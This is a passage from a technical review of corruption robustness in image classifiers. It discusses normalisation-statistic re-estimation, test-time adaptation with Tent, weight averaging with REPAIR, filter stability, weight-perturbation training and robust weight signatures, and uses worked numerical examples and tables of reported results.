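Some of the gain from fine-tuning may also come from better normalisation statistics. Lee and colleagues raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C at severity 5 from 18.2% to 51.6% by tuning its first block on labelled images. Marsden and colleagues raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 18.0% to 31.4% with new statistics alone, a gain about two fifths as large. This fraction is rough because the test procedures differed.

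A better comparison gives both standard and robust networks new normalisation statistics. Schneider and colleagues report the figures needed for this comparison for several ResNet-50s. In the table, a network's lead is the difference between its mCE and the standard model's.

| Training | mCE, stored statistics | mCE, new statistics | Lead, stored | Lead, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 76.7 | 62.2 | – | – |
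| Images repainted in artistic styles | 69.3 | 59.5 | 7.4 | 2.7 |
| Noise optimised to mislead the network | 63.4 | 53.6 | 13.3 | 8.6 |
| AugMix | 65.3 | 51.0 | 11.4 | 11.2 |

After normalisation statistics are re-estimated on the test images, AugMix keeps almost its entire lead over a standard model, so its weights must provide something that new statistics do not. A model trained on repainted images loses nearly two thirds of its lead, which suggests that this training mostly fixes errors that re-estimation would have fixed. A robust model's advantage over a standard one is therefore a poor measure of what its weights have learned, unless both models' statistics fit the test images.

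### Tent

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, go one step further and train the scales $\gamma$ and shifts $\beta$ while the network is in use. They have no labels for the test images, so they minimise the *entropy* of the predictions,

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c,$$

where $p_c$ is the probability that the network gives to class $c$. With two classes, a prediction of 50:50 has an entropy of 0.69 and one of 90:10 has 0.33. Low entropy thus means confidence, and on corrupted images confident predictions are more often correct. For each batch, Tent does the following:

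1. It measures $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ at every normalisation layer as the batch passes through.
2. It makes its predictions and computes their entropy.
3. It takes one gradient step on $\gamma$ and $\beta$ that lowers the entropy. The change takes effect from the next batch.

The scales and shifts make up less than 1% of the network's weights. On CIFAR-10-C at severity 5, a ResNet-26 had an error of 40.8% without adaptation, 17.3% with new statistics and 14.3% with Tent, so new statistics accounted for 23.5 points of Tent's 26.5-point improvement. On ImageNet-C, averaged over all severities, the error was 49.9% with new statistics and 44.0% with Tent. When Wang and colleagues let Tent adapt to all the test images before making its final predictions, the error fell to 42.3%.

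Training all the weights in this way never beat the unadapted network. A network can lower its entropy by confidently giving every image the same label, and training only the small set of scales and shifts seems to guard against this, though not completely. Marsden and colleagues ran Tent through 15 corruptions in sequence on CIFAR-100-C and measured 62.2% error, compared with 35.4% with new statistics alone and 46.4% with no adaptation.

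Wang and colleagues compared a network's features for noisy images with its features for the clean originals. Updating the normalisation statistics moved the noisy features closer to the clean ones. Tent moved them away from the clean ones and towards those of a network tuned on the correct labels, so its extra gain does not come from restoring the clean activations more exactly.

### Small batches, mixed corruptions and other architectures

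A mean and variance measured on a few images are unreliable. Schneider and colleagues therefore blend them with the stored ones:

$$\bar\mu = \frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_{\text{stored}} + \frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_{\text{new}},$$

and likewise for the variance. Here $n$ is the number of test images, and $N$ sets how many images the stored statistics count for. With $N = 16$, a single test image has a weight of 1/17, and even this lowered the ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 71.4. Without blending, it took about 8 images to do better than the stored statistics, and the gains levelled off at 16 to 32. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, likewise find that around 32 images are enough.

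The images in each batch must also be a representative sample of the classes. When Marsden and colleagues sorted the ImageNet-C images by class, so that each batch contained only a few classes, re-estimation raised the ResNet-50's error from 82.0% to 95.8%.

Batches that mix corruptions are a more basic problem, because statistics that are correct for the whole batch may not fit some of the images in it. If the four clean and four foggy images from the example are in one batch, the mean is 1.4 and the standard deviation about 0.97. The values for foggy images with strong edges then come out at −0.2, and the ReLU sets them to zero again.

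Adachi, Yamaguchi and Kumagai (2022), in *Covariance-Aware Feature Alignment with Pre-computed Source Statistics for Test-time Adaptation*, measured how much mixing reduces accuracy. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Test images | Stored statistics | New statistics |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, one corruption at a time | 63.8 | 80.3 |
| CIFAR-10-C, all types mixed | 63.5 | 67.6 |
| ImageNet-C, one type and severity at a time | 39.1 | 50.3 |
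| ImageNet-C, one type, severities mixed | 39.4 | 48.0 |
| ImageNet-C, everything mixed | 39.2 | 39.9 |

Mixing severities within a batch does little harm, but mixing corruption types removes nearly all of the gain from re-estimation on ImageNet-C. Re-estimation therefore relies on something close to an oracle that groups images into batches by corruption type, although it does not require the name of each type.

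Networks without batch normalisation have no stored statistics to replace. Transformers use *layer normalisation*, which computes a mean and variance from each input, so re-estimation left a vision transformer's ImageNet-C error at 60.2% in Marsden and colleagues' comparison. Tent could still train that network's scales and shifts, and lowered the error to 54.5%. Group normalisation also computes its statistics from each image separately, but it improved robustness much less than re-estimation did. A ResNet-50 that Schneider and colleagues trained with group normalisation had an mCE of 72.4, compared with 76.7 for batch normalisation with stored statistics and 62.2 with new ones.

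Pre-training on very large datasets can also remove the benefit of re-estimating the statistics. Re-estimation improved a ResNeXt-101, another ResNet variant, from 66.6 to 56.7 mCE when it was trained only on ImageNet. After pre-training on 3.5 billion Instagram images, the same design scored 51.7 with stored statistics and 51.6 with new ones. Nado and colleagues found that re-estimation made another heavily pre-trained network perform worse, and suspect that its training data already contained many images resembling the test corruptions.

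### Averaging networks shrinks their activations

Changing the weights can make stored statistics wrong even when every image is clean. In *REPAIR*, Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues (2022) studied this by averaging the weights of two independently trained networks, after reordering the filters of one to match the other's. The averaged networks still did badly because of *variance collapse*.

In the first layer, a channel of the averaged network outputs the average of the two original channels, $X_1$ and $X_2$. If these have equal variance and a correlation of $\rho$, then

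$$\mathrm{Var}\!\left(\frac{X_1+X_2}{2}\right) = \frac{1+\rho}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}(X_1).$$

Matched channels typically had a correlation of about 0.4, which leaves 70% of the variance. The calculation is exact only for the first layer, but the loss builds up with depth. By the final layers of VGG and ResNet-50 networks, the variance had dropped more than tenfold, so the activations hardly differed from one image to the next. Batch normalisation doesn't prevent this, because after training it divides by a stored variance that is now too large.

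REPAIR runs about 5,000 training images through the averaged network and rescales each channel so that its mean and standard deviation equal the average of those in the two original networks. For two ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10, this raised the averaged network's accuracy from 66.0% to 94.1%, close to the originals' 95.5%. For two ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet, the averaged network scored below 1% before correction. Correcting the outputs of the convolutional layers raised its accuracy to 53.2%, and correcting further points in the network raised it to 56.5%. In a network with batch normalisation after every convolutional layer, correcting those layers' outputs is mathematically the same as re-estimating the batch normalisation statistics.

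Layer normalisation makes the problem much milder. In a wide ResNet-20, the uncorrected midpoint reached 90.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with layer normalisation but 32.3% with batch normalisation. A transformer's normalisation layers are also easy to merge. According to *Rethinking Layer-wise Model Merging through Chain of Merges* (2025), averaging their scales and shifts comes as close as possible to the average of the original layers' outputs on the same input.

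Networks with a shared starting point should lose less variance, since their channels are more alike. With a correlation of 0.9, the formula predicts that 95% of the variance remains. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, likewise reports that variance-preserving methods help less when all the networks on the straight line between two models perform well.

### A control for weight addition

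Adding a weight difference is a different operation from averaging, and it can raise or lower a channel's variance. If the weight difference adds a term $D$ to a channel's activation $X$, the new variance is $\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(D) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(X, D)$. With $\mathrm{Var}(X) = 1$ and $\mathrm{Var}(D) = 0.5$, the total is 1.5 if $X$ and $D$ are uncorrelated and 0.5 if their covariance is −0.5, so the stored variance of 1 is wrong in both cases.

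An experimenter who keeps the standard model's statistics may therefore underrate a patch. Copying the robust model's statistics may overrate it, because they were computed on corrupted images during training. The patched network would then get the benefit of re-estimated statistics as well as that of the new weights, and the experimenter would attribute both to the weights.

One can separate the effect of the weights from that of the normalisation statistics by testing the standard and patched weights on the same corrupted images, each with stored and with re-estimated statistics. If both networks use re-estimated statistics, any remaining difference in accuracy comes from the weights. Re-estimating the statistics on clean images corrects only the mismatch that the patch created, while re-estimating them on corrupted images also compensates for the corruption.

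Cai and colleagues' main comparison for their patched networks doesn't include a standard model with re-estimated normalisation statistics. This omission matters most for ResNet-50, which normally has batch normalisation throughout, whereas VGG-16 exists in versions with and without it. A patch that raised a standard ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39% to 50% would do no better than re-estimation, which doesn't need a robust model to subtract from.

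## Which channels and weights withstand corruption

Even in a network trained only on clean images, some channels barely change when noise or fog alters the image, while others in the same layer change a lot. Researchers have told the two apart by comparing activations on clean and corrupted images, and have tried to make networks more robust by keeping the stable channels or repairing the fragile ones. These experiments are relevant to the claim about where networks store robustness, because they test which filters let a corruption through.

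### Scoring a channel's stability

Yang and colleagues divide the change in a channel's output by the change in the image. Let $x$ be a clean image and $h(x)$ its corrupted version, and let $z$ and $\hat z$ be the channel's activations on the two. The distortion ratio is

$$D = \frac{\lVert z-\hat z\rVert}{\lVert x-h(x)\rVert},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is a normalised version of the square root of the summed squares. A *robust feature* is a channel's output whose ratio lies below a chosen threshold $\gamma$. Averaging the ratio over many images gives the channel's score for that corruption.

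A channel is robust only with respect to a particular corruption. For example, a filter that averages four neighbouring pixels withstands noise better than one that subtracts a pixel from its neighbour, but it withstands brightening worse. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 typically changes the average by 0.05 and the difference by 0.14, so the ratios of output change to input change are about 0.5 and 1.4. Brightening every pixel by 0.1 changes the average by 0.1 and doesn't change the difference, so the ratios are 1 and 0.

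A low ratio doesn't make a channel useful either. A channel that outputs the same number for every image has a ratio of zero and carries no information.

Yang and colleagues found that in a ResNet-18 with standard training, the share of robust features was highest in the first stage and fell steadily with depth. The pattern held for Gaussian noise, fog and the other 13 corruptions.

### Removing half of the first-stage channels

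To test whether stable channels matter for the network's predictions, Yang and colleagues ranked the first-stage channels of a ResNet-18 by their average ratio and split them into a more robust and a less robust half. They set one half to zero and used clean images to train a new linear classifier on the resulting features. They repeated this for several intermediate depths and for the full network. They measured the accuracy gap, which is accuracy on clean images minus accuracy on corrupted images.

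The gap between clean and robust accuracy was smaller when the network kept the more robust half of its channels, at every depth and for all 15 corruptions. Because the experiment changes the channels and measures the effect, it is better evidence than a correlation between stability and accuracy. But a network with 40% clean and 30% robust accuracy has a smaller gap than one with 70% and 50%, although the second is better on both kinds of image. The result therefore shows that networks with the more robust half lose less accuracy to corruption, but not that they have higher robust accuracy.

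Borkar and Karam (2017), in *DeepCorrect*, ran blurred and noisy images through AlexNet, replaced the activations of one channel at a time with those from the clean originals, and recorded how much accuracy improved. Correcting only the most affected half of the channels in any single layer recovered much of the lost accuracy.

Clean activations aren't available in practice, so Borkar and Karam attached small trainable networks to the most affected channels without changing AlexNet's own weights. Training these 2.8 million parameters raised accuracy on blurred images from 23.1% to 50.7%, while fine-tuning all 61 million of AlexNet's parameters raised it to 46.0%. Correcting the most affected half of a layer's channels worked better than correcting the least affected three quarters, so the extra parameters alone can't explain the gain.

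### Do different corruptions affect the same filters?

In AlexNet's first layer, blur mainly affected the filters that detect edges, most of which ignore colour. Noise affected both edge filters and filters that respond to patches of particular colours. The two sets of affected filters partly overlapped.

Bianchi, Vendra and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Image Classification Robustness through Selective CNN-Filters Fine-Tuning*, counted how many first-layer filters were among the most sensitive to both blur and noise in two small networks. For each distortion, they ranked filters by how much work it would take to reshape the clean activation map into the distorted one, then compared the top quarters. These shared 6 of 8 filters in the CIFAR-10 network and 19 of 24 in the CIFAR-100 network. If the rankings were unrelated, the expected overlap would be about 2 and 6 filters.

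Bianchi and colleagues suggest that training against one distortion might therefore protect against the other, but they didn't test this. The overlap could equally make adding weight differences less effective. In the two-pixel example, the repair for blur exaggerates differences between pixels, including those caused by noise, whereas suppressing noise requires averaging them. If both repairs change the same filter, they may partly cancel.

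When distorted images were scarce, retraining only the most sensitive quarter of filters in the chosen layers worked better than retraining the least sensitive quarter or every filter. With more images or stronger distortion, retraining every filter worked best. In surgical fine-tuning, the advantage of changing few weights also shrank as the data grew.

### Building a network from stable filters

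Yang and colleagues turned their channel scores into a training method, also called Suppress and Diversify. It works on the first stage of the network:

1. Several times early in training, between epochs, it runs clean images and altered copies through the first stage and measures how similar the outputs are. The alterations are a change of contrast and added noise.
2. It stores the best set of filters so far. The score rewards stability and adds a bonus that grows over time, because filters tend to become better at telling objects apart as training proceeds.
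3. It discards the less stable half of the stored filters and replaces them with altered copies of the other half. To make a copy, it shuffles the filter's input channels and then flips or transposes it.
4. It puts the new set into the network, freezes it, and trains the remaining layers as usual.

For a ResNet-50, this lowered the mCE on ImageNet-C from 76.7 to 72.4, while clean accuracy fell from 75.7% to 74.5%. Average accuracy on the corrupted images rose from 39.2% to 42.7%.

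Selecting stable filters explains only part of this gain. On a ResNet-18, selection alone raised ImageNet-C accuracy from 32.9% to 33.5%, and adding the altered copies raised it to 34.8%. Making the copies by adding random noise to the weights worked about as well as flipping them. Accuracy ranged from 34.2% to 37.6% across eight training runs with different random seeds. All eight runs beat the standard model's 32.9%, but a one-point difference between variants of the method is weak evidence that one is better.

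The position in the network mattered more. Applying the method at the first stage raised ImageNet-C accuracy by 1.9 points. The gain was 0.3 points or less at the next two positions, and at the deepest position accuracy fell to 30.6%. Clean accuracy also fell there, from 69.2% to 66.5%, so some of the ImageNet-C loss probably comes from freezing deep layers before they have learned enough.

The results for single corruptions are uneven, as the example of the two filters would lead one to expect. With a modern training recipe, the ResNet-50's corruption error changed as follows (lower is better):

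| Corruption | Standard | Suppress and Diversify |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 67.5 | 57.0 |
| Pixelation | 80.7 | 54.7 |
| Snow | 64.6 | 67.0 |
| Fog | 48.8 | 52.5 |
| Brightness | 46.4 | 50.2 |

Filters that ignore fine detail would help with noise and pixelation but not with fog or brightness. But in ConvNeXt-Base, the same method lowered the fog error from 50.8 to 44.3 and slightly raised the pixelation error.

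Re-estimating the normalisation statistics also seems to provide most of the same benefit. When Yang and colleagues did this for both networks at severity 5, the standard model reached 31.5% and theirs 31.9%. This 0.4-point lead isn't strictly comparable to the 3.5-point lead with stored statistics, which is an average over all severities. Still, it is small, which suggests that the selected filters mainly prevent activation shifts that re-estimation would correct anyway.

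### Clean training makes early filters less stable

The same group (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) later examined when the first layers are most stable, in *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*. They compared a ResNet-18's features for clean and corrupted images throughout training. In the shallow layers, these features became steadily less similar, especially when the corruption was more severe. The deeper layers showed no such decline.

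They then tried two ways of preventing it in a ResNet-50. Freezing the shallow layers early in training raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 42.5%. Restoring an early copy of these layers partway through training, then updating them very slowly, raised it to 43.1%.

They interpret this as keeping robust features that the network learned early on, but one of their tests suggests a simpler explanation, that freezing helps by stopping clean training from making the first filters more sensitive. On a ResNet-18, they varied the freezing time from epoch 0 to epoch 40, and earlier freezing worked slightly better. Freezing at epoch 0 leaves these filters at their random starting values, so the network hasn't learned any robust features there.

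The paper also contains evidence that robustness does not lie only in the first layers. The researchers trained linear classifiers on features from several depths of networks trained with AugMix or with Mixup, which blends pairs of training images. Both methods clearly reduced the accuracy gap in deep layers but left it almost unchanged in shallow ones. AugMix kept nearly all its lead when Schneider and colleagues re-estimated the normalisation statistics, so its weights do contribute robustness, but little of that robustness is visible in the first layers' features.

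### How distortion is carried forward

Cai and colleagues found that training on corruptions changes early layers most, even though robust features are most common there and deep layers are more fragile. These findings are compatible because a deep layer's distortion ratio includes all the distortion passed on by earlier layers.

Suppose each of ten layers multiplies the distortion by 1.2. The ratio is 1.2 after the first layer and about 6.2 after the tenth, so the last layer looks five times less robust than the first, although all ten behave identically. If training halves the first layer's factor to 0.6, the ratio halves at every layer, whereas halving only the tenth layer's factor lowers the ratio just at the tenth.

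This arithmetic doesn't fully explain why the first layer is the best place to intervene, because the final ratio halves in both cases. The first layer probably has the advantage because noise in the pixels differs from objects in simple ways, such as its fine scale, so a filter can suppress the noise and keep the objects. Later layers receive features that mix the two, and a ReLU may already have removed information needed to separate them.

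*Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks* (2016) compares the first and last convolutional layers of a VGG-16. Noise caused many activations in the first layer, and these carried through to the last. Blur hardly affected the first layer's outputs, but the last layer's could still differ considerably from those for the undistorted image. A low distortion ratio in the first layer therefore does not mean that the layer has dealt with blur.

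### From corrupted images to perturbed weights

Trinh and colleagues also trace a corruption through the layers, but translate its effect into a change of weights. Their starting point is the identity for a single neuron, introduced earlier with numbers:

$$w^\top(x+\epsilon) = \big(w\circ(1+\epsilon/x)\big)^\top x.$$

The symbol $\circ$ means multiplying entry by entry. The factor $1+\epsilon/x$ depends on the image, so the identity doesn't give one fixed direction in weight space for fog.

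For a whole network, Trinh and colleagues obtain a single weight change by averaging over the training images. The argument has three steps:

1. The corruption shifts the input of every layer. If the shift is bounded and the loss has no abrupt changes in slope, the loss rises by at most a term proportional to the shift plus a term that depends on its square. (The loss is the quantity that training minimises.)
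2. The proportional term looks just like the effect of a small weight change on clean images. One can therefore choose a relative change for each weight so that both effects are equal on average over the training set.
3. If the loss curves upwards around the current weights, the loss after this weight change is at least as large as the proportional term predicts.

Together these steps give

$$\mathcal{L}(\omega;\, g(S)) \;\le\; \mathcal{L}(\omega\circ\xi_g;\, S) + \frac{C_g}{2}\lVert\omega\rVert^2.$$

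Here $\omega$ is all the weights, $S$ is the clean training set and $g(S)$ is its corrupted version. The vector $\xi_g$ holds one factor per weight, and $C_g$ is a constant that depends on the corruption. A network thus has a low loss on corrupted images if its weights are small and it still does well on clean images after each weight is multiplied by its factor.

The averaging loses the differences between images. For example, if a network has one weight, $w = 2$, and fog changes one image from 1 to 2 and another from 4 to 4.5, the outputs rise from 2 and 8 to 4 and 9. To produce the foggy outputs from the clean images, the weight would have to be multiplied by 2 for the first image and by 1.125 for the second. If both outputs affect the loss equally, the averaged factor is $1 + (1+0.5)/(1+4) = 1.3$. With this factor, the clean images give 2.6 and 10.4, which add up to 13, as the foggy outputs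 do, but neither matches the foggy output for its image.

The factor $\xi_g$ also can't serve as a robustness patch, because it makes clean images about as difficult as corrupted ones instead of making corrupted images easier. The theorem rests on strong assumptions. Trinh and colleagues expect the loss to curve upwards at the end of training but not necessarily before, and their proof covers plain feedforward networks without normalisation or attention layers. The constant $C_g$ may also be so large that the bound is of little use for a real network.

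### Training under random weight noise

The theorem motivates a simple training method called DAMP (Data Augmentation via Multiplicative Perturbation), which uses no corrupted images. It splits each batch of images into smaller groups. For each group, it multiplies every weight by a random factor with mean 1 and computes the gradient at these perturbed weights. It then updates the original weights using the average of these gradients. For the ResNet-50, the factors had a standard deviation of 0.1, so a weight of 0.50 usually fell between 0.45 and 0.55. Training takes about as long as usual.

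Random factors won't match $\xi_g$ for any particular corruption. Trinh and colleagues assume that robustness to the simulated disturbances carries over to real ones, which only experiments can confirm. In their tests with smaller networks, DAMP improved accuracy under every corruption without lowering clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, training on zoom blur alone gave better average robustness than DAMP but reduced accuracy on clean and brightened images.

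The noise has to be multiplicative. When Trinh and colleagues added random numbers to the weights instead, robustness was only slightly better than with ordinary training. A likely reason is that the weights of a ReLU network have no fixed scale. Multiplying one layer by 10 and dividing the next by 10 doesn't change what the network computes. But after this rescaling, the same added noise matters ten times less in the first layer and ten times more in the second, while the effect of multiplicative noise stays the same.

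### The link to sharpness-aware training

*Sharpness-aware minimisation* (SAM) is an earlier method that also perturbs weights during training, but it looks for the worst perturbation instead of a random one:

$$\min_\omega \max_{\lVert\xi\rVert\le\rho} \mathcal{L}(\omega+\xi).$$

It favours flat regions of weight space, where no small step of length $\rho$ raises the loss much. Its successor ASAM scales the perturbation to the size of each weight. Trinh and colleagues show that ASAM approximately trains against the worst *multiplicative* perturbation. They replace $\omega+\xi$ with $\omega+\omega\circ\xi$ and approximate the loss by a straight line, which gives the perturbed weights

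$$\omega + \rho\,\frac{\omega^2\circ\nabla\mathcal{L}}{\lVert\omega\circ\nabla\mathcal{L}\rVert}.$$

This is the point at which ASAM computes its gradient, if one leaves out a second-order term, as SAM also does.

For example, with weights of 2 and 0.1, equal gradients and $\rho = 0.1$, SAM adds about 0.07 to both weights, which raises the small one by 71% and the large one by 3.5%. The multiplicative version raises the large weight by about 0.2 and leaves the small one almost unchanged.

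The ImageNet results below are error rates in per cent, with the ImageNet-C figures averaged over all corruptions and severities. The baseline is training with dropout, which randomly switches off units. ViT-S/16 is a small vision transformer. One epoch of SAM or ASAM takes twice as long as one of DAMP, so 100 epochs of SAM take as long as 200 of DAMP.

| Network | Method | Epochs | Clean error | ImageNet-C error |
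|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | dropout | 90 | 23.6 | 61.7 |
| ResNet-50 | DAMP | 90 | 23.8 | 58.6 |
| ResNet-50 | SAM | 90 | 23.2 | 60.2 |
| ResNet-50 | ASAM | 90 | 22.8 | 58.9 |
| ViT-S/16 | dropout | 200 | 28.7 | 66.9 |
| ViT-S/16 | DAMP | 200 | 23.8 | 55.6 |
| ViT-S/16 | SAM | 100 | 23.9 | 55.6 |
| ViT-S/16 | ASAM | 100 | 24.0 | 55.1 |

On the ResNet-50, DAMP lowers ImageNet-C error by 3.1 points with almost no change in clean error. On the transformer, it lowers ImageNet-C error by 11.3 points, but clean error also falls by 5 points, so part of the gain comes from better classification in general. With the same computing time, DAMP, SAM and ASAM perform almost equally well on the transformer. When Trinh and colleagues trained the transformer for 500 epochs with strong data augmentation, DAMP's advantage over dropout on ImageNet-C shrank to 1.5 points (43.2% error with DAMP, 44.7%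 with dropout).

More recently reported gains from SAM are similar in size. In *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026), SAM raised a ResNet-18's accuracy from 74.8% to 76.6% on CIFAR-10-C and from 48.1% to 51.5% on CIFAR-100-C. On CIFAR-10-C, accuracy rose most under blur, by about 4 points, and didn't change under weather corruptions. These methods perturb the whole network's weights and never use a particular corruption, so we can learn little from them about where a network would store robustness to fog alone.

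## Extracting robustness by subtracting trained models

To find robustness in the weights, Cai and colleagues trained a standard and a robust network from the same starting weights. They compared how far each network's weights moved in training and kept the part of the robust network's movement that the standard network did not share. This part was largest in the early layers and pointed in similar directions for similar corruptions. The method of separating it matters because plain subtraction would give a weight difference with quite different properties.

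### From two networks to a signature

For a given architecture and dataset, Cai and colleagues do the following:

1. They choose starting weights $\theta_{\text{init}}$.
2. They train a standard model $\theta_{\text{std}}$ from these weights on clean images. Its movement is $v_{\text{base}} = \theta_{\text{std}} - \theta_{\text{init}}$.
3. For each corruption $c$, they train a robust model $\theta_c$ from the same starting weights on images with that corruption, at severity 5. Its movement is $v_c = \theta_c - \theta_{\text{init}}$.
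4. They subtract from $v_c$ its projection on $v_{\text{base}}$. The remainder is the *robust weight signature*, or RWS.

Each robust model sees only one of the 19 corruption types, because a mixture would make it impossible to say which corruption a signature belongs to. If one writes all the weights as a single long vector, step 4 is

$$\mathrm{RWS}_c = v_c - k\,v_{\text{base}}, \qquad k = \frac{v_c\cdot v_{\text{base}}}{\lVert v_{\text{base}}\rVert^2}.$$

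The number $k$ measures how far the robust model moved in the standard model's direction, as a multiple of the standard model's own movement.

For example, suppose a network has two weights, with $v_{\text{base}} = (3, 4)$ and $v_c = (4, 5)$. The dot product is $12 + 20 = 32$ and the squared length of $v_{\text{base}}$ is 25, so $k = 32/25 = 1.28$. The projection is $(3.84,\ 5.12)$, and subtracting it from $v_c$ leaves a signature of $(0.16,\ -0.12)$. The signature is at right angles to $v_{\text{base}}$, since $3 \times 0.16 - 4 \times 0.12 = 0$.

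The plain difference between the two models, $\theta_c - \theta_{\text{std}}$, is $(1, 1)$, which is about seven times as long as the signature. Its component along $v_{\text{base}}$ is $(0.84,\ 1.12)$, and subtracting that component gives the signature $(0.16,\ -0.12)$ again. A signature is therefore always the plain difference minus its component along the standard model's movement.

Cai and colleagues remove that part because a robust model also has to learn to recognise objects, so much of the change in its weights would have happened without any corruption. They assume that the weights encode this ordinary learning and the robustness in nearly orthogonal directions, an assumption they call "somewhat gross".

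Projection may not separate the two cleanly. Suppose both training runs make the same useful change $u$, the standard run adds a random deviation $a$, and the robust run adds a change $b$, with all three at right angles to each other. If $u$ has a squared length of 4 and $a$ of 1, then $k = 4/5$ and the signature is $0.2u + b - 0.8a$. The signature still contains a fifth of the shared change $u$, which the plain difference, $b - a$, would remove completely.

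Whether to project therefore has to be decided by experiment. Cai and colleagues say that plain subtraction did not produce effective signatures, especially when they added several together, but they give no figures. They suspect this is because a standard and a robust model are further apart, or less linearly connected, than a pre-trained model and its fine-tuned version, for which plain subtraction works.

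### What "column space" can mean

Cai and colleagues describe step 4 as a projection onto the "column space" of $v_{\text{base}}$, computed with a matrix pseudoinverse. The column space of a matrix contains every linear combination of its columns. A vector has only one column, so its column space is the line through it, and the projection is the formula above. But arranging the weights of a convolutional layer as a matrix may give a very different result.

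For example, suppose $v_{\text{base}}$ is the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Every column of two numbers is a combination of $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 4)$. The projection of $v_c$ is then $v_c$ itself, so the signature is zero whatever the robust model has learned.

The same would happen in most layers of a real network. The second layer of VGG-16 has 64 filters with 576 weights each. In a matrix with one row per filter, the 576 columns would normally span the whole 64-dimensional space and leave no signature. The first layer is the exception because its filters have 27 weights each, and 27 columns can't span 64 dimensions. With one column per filter instead, only the first layer would lose its signature.

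The paper doesn't specify the arrangement, but its results fit the vector reading best, because the signatures are largest in the shallow layers and still present in the deep ones. One could compute $k$ once for the whole network or separately for each layer, and the algebra below holds either way.

### What patching does to the weights

To patch a standard model, Cai and colleagues add the signature with a coefficient $\alpha$. Substituting the definitions gives

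$$\begin{aligned}
\theta_{\text{std}} + \alpha\,\mathrm{RWS}_c &= \theta_{\text{init}} + v_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,(v_c - k\,v_{\text{base}}) \\
&= \theta_{\text{init}} + (1-\alpha k)\,v_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,v_c.
\end{aligned}$$

Interpolation between the standard and the robust model gives

$$\theta_{\text{std}} + \alpha\,(\theta_c - \theta_{\text{std}}) = \theta_{\text{init}} + (1-\alpha)\,v_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,v_c.$$

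The two differ by $\alpha(1-k)\,v_{\text{base}}$. Apart from the trivial cases in which $\alpha$ or $v_{\text{base}}$ is zero, they agree only when $k = 1$, that is, when the robust model has moved exactly as far as the standard model in the standard model's direction. In the two-weight example, with the starting point at $(0, 0)$, they diverge quickly:

| $\alpha$ | Signature added | Interpolation |
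|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3.00, 4.00) | (3.00, 4.00) |
| 0.5 | (3.08, 3.94) | (3.50, 4.50) |
| 1 | (3.16, 3.88) | (4.00, 5.00) |

Interpolation at $\alpha = 1$ recovers the robust model, because adding $\theta_c - \theta_{\text{std}}$ to $\theta_{\text{std}}$ gives $\theta_c$, provided the normalisation statistics are transferred too. This holds for any pair of networks, however badly the points in between perform. So making a standard model robust by adding the full, unprojected difference is no evidence that networks store robustness linearly. Evidence has to come from operations whose result is not fixed in advance, such as adding only a fraction of the difference, restricting it to some layers, or adding it to another model.

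Networks patched with projected signatures can be less accurate than the specialist robust models. On CIFAR-10, a VGG-16 patched in all layers averaged 75.35% under corruption, compared with 88.97% for the specialists. The gap was much smaller for a ResNet-50 on Tiny-ImageNet, which scored 53.64% after patching, compared with 55.97% for the specialists. Mismatched normalisation statistics may account for some of these gaps. Adding a single full, unprojected difference would reproduce the specialist and its accuracy, so Cai and colleagues' complaint about plain subtraction must concern differences taken from only some layers, or sums of several differences.

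They also describe changing $\alpha$ as interpolating between the early layers of the two models, but this description is exact only for $k = 1$. They make the same point about combining signatures, which they say differs from interpolating the robust models.

### The starting weights

Cai and colleagues first trained the standard and robust models from the same random weights, and this "did not suffice" to produce useful signatures. Their explanation is that training from scratch is long and involves many random factors, so two networks can end up far apart even when they share their initial weights and dataset. They then tried two other starting points:

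- **Weights pre-trained on ImageNet.** Both the standard and the robust models continue from there. This became the default because the signatures transferred better between datasets.
- **The finished standard model.** They train a standard model from scratch and use it as the starting point for all robust models.

Both gave better and more stable signatures. But when the standard model is the starting point, $v_{\text{base}}$ is zero, so there is nothing to project onto and the signature is just $\theta_c - \theta_{\text{std}}$, an ordinary task vector. Plain subtraction therefore did give usable signatures in this case, and its problems elsewhere may come less from the missing projection than from the distance between two separately trained networks.

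Subtracting trained models has also extracted robustness to *quantisation*, which saves memory by rounding each weight to one of a few values (eight for three-bit weights). *Zero-Shot Quantization via Weight-Space Arithmetic* (2026) describes fine-tuning the same pre-trained network on one task twice, once normally and once with simulated rounding. The researchers subtracted the first network's weights from the second's, without any projection, and added the difference to a network for another task. This raised that network's accuracy after rounding to three bits by up to 60%.

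They also proved that, for almost every shared starting point, the two training runs do not end up with their hidden units swapped. Such a swap would leave matching units in different positions, so subtracting one network's weights from the other's might not make sense. The theorem's assumptions suit vision transformers trained with AdamW, and it rules out only exact swaps. It does not distinguish between random and pre-trained starting weights, so if it carries over to convolutional networks, exact swaps can't be why random weights failed in Cai and colleagues' experiments.

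### Which layers change

To compare layers, Cai and colleagues divided the length of each layer's signature by the length of that layer's weights in the standard model, then averaged the result over corruption types. In VGG-16 on Tiny-ImageNet, the first five of the 13 convolutional layers accounted for more than 65% of the total. These five layers hold about 555,000 weights, less than 4% of those in the network.

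The total appears to add up relative changes, so 65% is not necessarily the share of the whole weight change. For example, a signature of length 1 in an early layer of length 4 counts as 25%, while one of length 2 in a later layer of length 40 counts as 5%. The early layer would contribute more to the total even though its weights moved less. A relative measure still makes more sense, because the weights of a ReLU network have no fixed scale.

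Signatures for different corruptions were also less alike in the early layers. Cai and colleagues measured this with *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. They conclude that the early layers carry more information about the particular corruption.

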